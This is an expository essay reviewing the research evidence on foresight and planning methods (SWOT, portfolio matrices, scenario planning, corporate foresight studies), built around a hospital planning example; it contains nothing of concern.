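The hospital's planners could add a base rate in an afternoon. As an invented example, they might find 12 past changes that promised to move patients out of hospital, such as day surgery, and that three of them moved a fifth of the relevant patients within ten years. The base rate would then be 25%, but the planners have given home care a 50% chance. To justify raising the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, they need evidence that is three times as likely to appear if home care will spread as if it won't. The insurers' payments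 and the new devices may be strong enough evidence, but the planners now have to say that they are.

Independent estimates and averaging are more common. Delphi surveys use both, with the median as the average, and so do teams whose raters score each signal independently before comparing notes. In intuitive logics workshops, participants mostly discuss the drivers together before voting, so the first confident speaker can influence every vote. Expert panels that discuss their cross-impact scores until they agree also lose some of the independence that makes an average useful.

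Feedback on results is the component that protocols most often lack, and also the one with the weakest evidence here. Delphi gives experts feedback on what their colleagues think, but not on who was right. Scoblic and Tetlock's clusters of short-term questions and the procedure that RAND developed with Metaculus would both provide results to learn from. The scores of returning volunteers in the tournament suggest that seeing a score isn't enough to make someone a better forecaster. But the Good Judgment Project needed scores to identify its superforecasters, and the hospital needs them to find out which of its planners to listen to.

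## SWOT, portfolio matrices and foresight programmes in firms

A board that decides against a structured foresight protocol will probably use a simpler framework, such as a SWOT chart or a portfolio matrix, so the protocol is worth its extra cost only if it works better. Although many business schools teach these simpler frameworks, researchers have tested them surprisingly little.

### How firms use SWOT lists

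Hill and Westbrook (1997), in *SWOT Analysis*, reviewed 50 companies in a British government scheme to improve planning in manufacturing. More than 20 had used a SWOT, with the help of 14 consulting firms. The lists averaged over 40 factors, and many of the descriptions were too general to mean anything. Nobody ranked or verified the factors, or used the lists in later stages of planning.

Long lists make it harder to see how factors affect each other. A list of 40 factors contains 780 pairs, far more than a group can discuss in an afternoon.

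Hill and Westbrook's study shows how firms used SWOT but not whether it made their decisions worse. It had no comparison group, and firms might have ignored the results of another method just as thoroughly. Two years later, Menon and co-authors surveyed 212 managers at large American companies and linked SWOT to worse performance. But companies in trouble may be more likely to hold a SWOT session, so the link doesn't show that SWOT caused the poor results.

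Others blame the users and think the method can be repaired. In *Making SWOT Analysis Work*, Piercy and Giles (1989) wrote that firms normally used SWOT "very badly and to little effect". They proposed a five-point approach based on their experience with marketing planning in various companies. A comparison with ordinary SWOT would have been stronger evidence.

*Exploring SWOT analysis*, a review of a decade of academic articles, argues that research supports SWOT as a planning tool. The articles apply it to companies, industries and countries, and teachers use it in business school cases. This shows that SWOT is popular and easy to adapt, but not that it improves decisions. A better defence is that it takes about two hours, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile. The main risk is that a board fills in the four boxes and thinks it has finished planning.

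### Decisions made with a portfolio matrix

A portfolio matrix sorts a company's products on two scales. The best-known version, from the Boston Consulting Group, uses market growth and the product's market share compared with its main competitor's. A product that is high on both is a "star", and one that is low on both is a "dog". A product with a large share of a slow-growing market is a "cash cow", and one with a small share of a fast-growing market is a "question mark". The usual advice is to invest in stars and avoid spending money on dogs.

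*Effects of portfolio planning methods on decision making* (Armstrong and Brodie, 1994) tested whether the matrix would mislead people who already had all the facts they needed. The 1,015 participants were undergraduates, MBA students and middle managers on courses in six countries. Each chose one of two investments for a company whose stated aim was to maximise profits.

- Sunbars, a star, needed $1.8 million for advertising. It would return $400,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second and $100,000 in each of the next eight.
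- Digits, a dog, needed $1.5 million for a better way of making the product. It would save $500,000 a year for ten years.

The Sunbars campaign returns $1.5 million in total, less than it costs. At the 12% discount rate that Armstrong and Brodie used, it loses about $0.8 million in present value, while the Digits project gains about $1.3 million.

The researchers randomly gave some participants a textbook description of the matrix and others an explanation of net present value, the standard way of discounting future profits. A control group received neither.

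| Information received | Participants | Chose the losing project |
|---|---|---|
| The matrix | 296 | 63.5% |
| Neither | 228 | 44.7% |
| Net present value | 232 | 37.1% |

The matrix clearly made decisions worse. The benefit of explaining net present value is less certain, because a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten on a two-sided test. Even in the control group, almost half chose the losing project. Many of them said they were backing the better product, which is also the idea behind the matrix.

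In their summary, Armstrong and Brodie emphasise a larger figure: 87% of the people who used the matrix in their analysis chose the losing project. But these people had chosen to use it, and those who calculated profits instead may already have been better with numbers. The comparison between randomly assigned groups, 63.5% against 44.7%, is the fairer estimate of the harm.

The participants may also have used the matrix because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Their instructions said that they had just attended a course on the method and were wondering whether it might help. To check this, the researchers gave 40 middle managers both the matrix and a method based on profits. The losing project was chosen by 60% of them, compared with 62% of managers given only the matrix and 36% of those given only a profit method. The groups were small, but the result suggests that teaching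 people a sound method does not necessarily stop a poor one from misleading them.

A more serious limitation is that Armstrong and Brodie designed the task so that the matrix could only do harm. They wanted to include a case in which it would help, but neither they nor the colleagues they challenged could devise one. The experiment therefore can't show how often the matrix misleads real companies. They cite research that found more products in the "dog" category than in any other, many of them highly profitable, so conflicts between the label and the profits may be common.

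The hospital could make the same mistake. If the planners labelled home care a star and the wards a dog, the board might reject a new heating system for the wards that would pay for itself in three years. Scenario names can have a similar effect, which is a good reason to show the board the costs and probabilities alongside the names.

### The missing comparison with a full protocol

No published study seems to have compared teams using a full foresight protocol with teams using SWOT or a two-by-two matrix on the same task. There is also little basis for choosing among the more elaborate methods. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles and found no theoretical or empirical reason to prefer one way of building scenarios to another.

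The closest thing to such a test is a 2008 study by David Groves and colleagues at RAND, which the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) summarises. Managers, technical staff and elected officials at a water agency in southern California considered how climate change might affect its plans. They saw the uncertainty presented as traditional scenarios, as probability forecasts, and as scenarios from a method called scenario discovery, in which analysts run a plan through a computer model under many conditions and look for the combinations of conditions that make it fail.

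The participants found traditional scenarios the easiest to understand and explain, and thought they presented the information most objectively, but said they provided less of what was needed for planning. They rated scenario discovery the most valuable for comparing risks and choosing between plans, but also the hardest to understand and the least objective. Groves had helped develop scenario discovery, and the study measured opinions, not whether anyone chose a better plan. It still suggests that the easiest method to present to a board may not be the most helpful to it.

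A fair comparison would also give each method the same amount of time. A team that spent two months on a protocol would probably know more about home care than one that spent two hours on a SWOT, even if the protocol's steps added nothing. If the SWOT team also had two months for research, any remaining difference would be easier to attribute to the steps.

### Foresight and company results

In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared scenario use with company results in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. Reviewers describe their findings differently. According to the European Environment Agency's review, companies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital in both industries. An earlier review, summarised in the same document, found mixed results for water companies and better profits only for IT companies, where the link with customer-related measures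 was weaker. Balarezo and Nielsen call the results "tenuous at best" because the sample was small and the researchers did not control for other influences. They also note that scenario users did worse on some non-financial measures.

Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret because, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, stronger firms may be more likely to practise scenario planning. A profitable consultancy can spare three people for a month to write scenarios, while a struggling one needs them for client work.

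Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to deal with this by measuring foresight years before results. In autumn 2008 they surveyed managers at large European companies. They scored each company's foresight on 35 questions about how it looked for signals, interpreted them and tried out responses. Another ten questions measured how much foresight the company needed, given how complex and changeable its surroundings were. They put each company in one of four categories and looked up its results for 2015.

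| Category | Foresight compared with need | Average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Matches it | 16% |
| Neurotic | Exceeds it | About 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level short | About 10% |
| In danger | Two or more levels short | About 9% |

The average for the companies' industries was 12%. Between 2008 and 2015, the market value of vigilant companies grew by an average of 75%, compared with 25% for the whole sample. Vigilant companies made up 63% of the companies in the top fifth of their industry for profitability and 24% of those in the bottom fifth.

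These differences are large, but they come from few companies. Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 companies, received usable answers from 83, and found profit figures for 70 of those and market values for 42. The percentages they reported fit ten vigilant companies among 16 at the top and four among 17 at the bottom. If those counts are right, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If two of the ten vigilant companies at the top had been in another category, that figure would be about 16%. Rohrbeck and Kum did not test whether the gaps could be due to chance, and counted any gap of more than 15% as significant.

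The categories therefore matter a great deal, and a company can easily change category. Rohrbeck and Kum converted average answers on a five-point scale into levels, so an average just under 3 counted as level two and an average of 3 as level three. They used the lowest of a company's three foresight levels as its overall foresight level, and the higher of two levels as its level of need. On one of the three foresight scales, which has only nine questions, a single answer one point higher could turn a vulnerable company into a vigilant one. Averaging the levels would also have been reasonable, and would have moved some companies to other categories. Rohrbeck and Kum don't say whether they settled these rules before they saw the companies' results.

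The measure of need has another weakness. It depends partly on how well a company says it can forecast technology or its competitors' behaviour. A company that is good at foresight might well answer that its surroundings are fairly predictable. Its need would then look lower, making it more likely to count as vigilant.

Rohrbeck and Kum deal with reverse causation better than Phelps and colleagues did. If successful companies had better foresight because they were better at everything, the vigilant ones should already have been ahead in 2008, but the top performers that year were less well prepared than the bottom ones. This finding creates a problem for another of their tests, which sorted companies into bottom, middle and top performers and found that 40% of vigilant companies moved up a group or more, compared with 9% of the rest. A company's results in any year depend partly on luck,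 so companies near the bottom tend to rise and those near the top tend to fall, whatever their foresight. Starting in 2008 makes the problem worse, because the financial crisis made that year unusually bad for many firms.

A return to normal can't explain why the vigilant companies ended up above average. Some may already have been changing course in 2008 and set up a foresight unit as part of that effort. New managers, more research spending or a different owner could then explain both the unit and the later profits. Rohrbeck and Kum recommend larger studies that account for such factors.

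The researchers also looked for causes in individual companies. The vigilant companies that did well included a car manufacturer with scouts around the world and a health company that launched services such as malaria-detection apps. The companies that did badly had mostly kept to their existing business. The researchers chose these cases because they fitted the predicted pattern, so they are useful as illustrations but weak as evidence. Studying companies that failed despite good foresight or thrived despite poor foresight would have tested the explanation better.

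People who cite the study tend to omit its caveats. The World Economic Forum (2023), for example, writes that Rohrbeck and Kum studied "close to 90" firms and were able to measure the impact of foresight on performance. The performance figures come from 70 firms and 42 firms and show only a correlation.

Other researchers have asked participants whether their organisation improved, which is quicker but gives weaker evidence. Balarezo and Nielsen describe two such studies. In one, interviews with managers at nine companies gave some signs that scenario planning had helped. In the other, people at eight organisations felt their organisation was better at learning afterwards. But *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, a quasi-experiment (a study that does not assign people to groups at random), found no significant change in how agile participants thought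 their organisation was.

### Why scenarios often go unused

The European Environment Agency's review, which RAND researchers wrote, covered 52 studies of scenario work and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about its benefits. The reviewers thought scenario work could help organisations learn and plan for several futures, but they found no study that checked whether organisations that tested their strategies against scenarios did better afterwards.

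Some scenarios go unused because they contain little that managers didn't already expect. The review describes an American government commission that examined 20 sets of national security scenarios in 1999 and found that they mostly extended current worries. Van Notten and co-authors compared 22 scenario studies and found that half included no sudden break from the past, including all those based on computer models. Balarezo and Nielsen cite a similar comparison of 13 studies of Russia's future, in which the studies kept returning to a best case, a worst case, more of the same, and differences between regions.

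Public agencies also need many groups with different aims to agree on what the scenarios mean. Two researchers sat in on more than 20 meetings at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. They watched a team choose two axes after several rounds of consultation, but the people it had consulted then rejected the choice. Some team members wanted to use the axes to organise workshops and then drop them, while others wanted to keep them. The institute settled the disagreement by publishing several documents that treated the axes differently. This kept the project going but would not have helped a minister who wanted one set of futures to plan for.

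Wack later wrote that even at Shell, the first scenarios interested managers but did not change their decisions. The scenarios became useful when the planners fitted them to the managers' concerns and asked the managers how they would respond. Balarezo and Nielsen point out that this took years and a great deal of money and staff time. A regional hospital network that runs one workshop should not expect the same results.

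### Climate scenarios as box-ticking

Companies sometimes write scenarios because a regulator or investors expect them to. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and co-authors of 24 large Australian companies in six sectors with high exposure to climate change. Wade and co-authors found that few of the companies could point to a changed decision, and that the companies used different temperature projections, data and assumptions. Investors therefore couldn't compare two companies' results, and a company could pick the future in which it looked best. Some companies rely on outside consultants for the work, so their own managers may learn little from it.

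The researchers worked from published reports, and a company might have good reasons for not publishing how a scenario changed its investment plans. Some apparent box-ticking could therefore be discretion. But companies also like to tell investors about sensible decisions, so discretion probably doesn't explain most of the omissions.

Australia has since made climate reporting mandatory for large companies, and the first reports have similar gaps. Partis (2026), in *Early climate disclosures lack quantification and strategy, analysis finds*, describes a consulting firm's analysis of 33 of them. Most of the companies declared serious climate risks, but few had quantified those risks or had strong strategies for dealing with them. The firm sells help with such problems, so it has an interest in finding them. According to *Climate scenarios*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors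 (AICD), the time horizons in the first reports also varied substantially.

The University of Sydney's *Climate reporting drives firms to build capability and seek external expertise* (2026) presents two reports that found large organisations had built up significant skills in climate reporting. But a company can become very good at producing the report without using it to make decisions. A regulator could learn more by asking each company to name one decision that its scenarios had changed, or to explain why they had changed none.

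### Rejected scenarios at NASA

The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected their planning team's scenarios in 2006. But the centre later took up the idea of linking NASA with commercial and international partners, created the post of chief technologist, formed new partnerships with industry, and began to use the scenarios' vocabulary. González and Heracleous, who studied the case, credit the scenario work with starting these changes. They attribute the rejection to the centre's past success, its culture and the distribution of power within it.

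The scenarios may have had less influence than this suggests. In 2006 NASA began paying private companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the space station, and commercial spaceflight grew quickly afterwards. The centre would have had strong reasons to work with those companies even without the scenarios. The exercise may still have made the change easier by giving people a name for the new role before they needed it, but we can't separate the two explanations in this case.

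The planning team came from outside the centre's leadership, which probably helped it take commercial spaceflight seriously but also made its work easier to reject. The hospital could reduce the risk of rejection by including one or two board members in its scenario team, though the team would lose some independence.

### A scenario exercise that failed and one that worked

Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, compare a failed exercise with a successful one. The failed exercise, which Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright first reported in 2002, was at a large company they call Beta Co. The company depended on one main product, which new technology was likely to replace. Nine senior managers, interviewed before the workshops, thought that continuing as before was dangerous but that they lacked the skills to do anything else. One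 called the team "talented amateurs". Some said that the decision belonged to the board, and others that there was no hurry. One manager said that the company needed to diversify now, but also that it would probably be fine for ten years if it didn't.

The scenarios made things worse. They showed the managers clearly that the product would eventually disappear, but none of the alternatives the managers came up with worked across the different futures, and the company carried on with its old strategy.

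Wright and colleagues explain this with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. People who face a serious threat search carefully for a solution only if they believe that a better option exists and that they have time to find it. If they see danger in every option and no hope of a better one, they protect themselves from the stress by delaying, leaving the decision to someone else, or exaggerating the strengths of their current plan. Beta Co.'s managers did all three. Vivid scenarios add to the stress without adding an option, so they can make people cling harder to the old plan.

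The successful exercise was at a Scottish company that blended and bottled whisky. Its managers initially aimed to bottle 25% more. During the workshops an outsider questioned how the company made its money, and the managers realised that they were carrying other firms' risks. They kept large stocks of bottles and labels for their suppliers' benefit, and rearranged production at their own expense whenever customers ordered late. They proposed that the company manage the supply chain for its whole corporate group. Eighteen months later, a director said that it was doing so.

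The comparison offers a plausible reason why the same method can help one company and not another, but it rests on two cases, and Wright worked on both. "Success" here means the company changed its strategy without much conflict. Wright and colleagues give no evidence on whether its profits improved.

They suggest that interviews before a workshop can show whether an organisation is ready for scenarios, but they analysed the whisky company's interviews already knowing how the exercise had ended. A consultant could test the idea by interviewing managers at 20 companies before their workshops, having someone else predict from the transcripts which exercises would change a decision, and sealing the predictions until a year after the workshops. The hospital can use a simpler version now. If its interviews show that the board sees no acceptable alternative to the full-size wing, the planners should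 work out the staged wing and the home-care programme in some detail before they show anyone a scenario in which the new beds stay empty.
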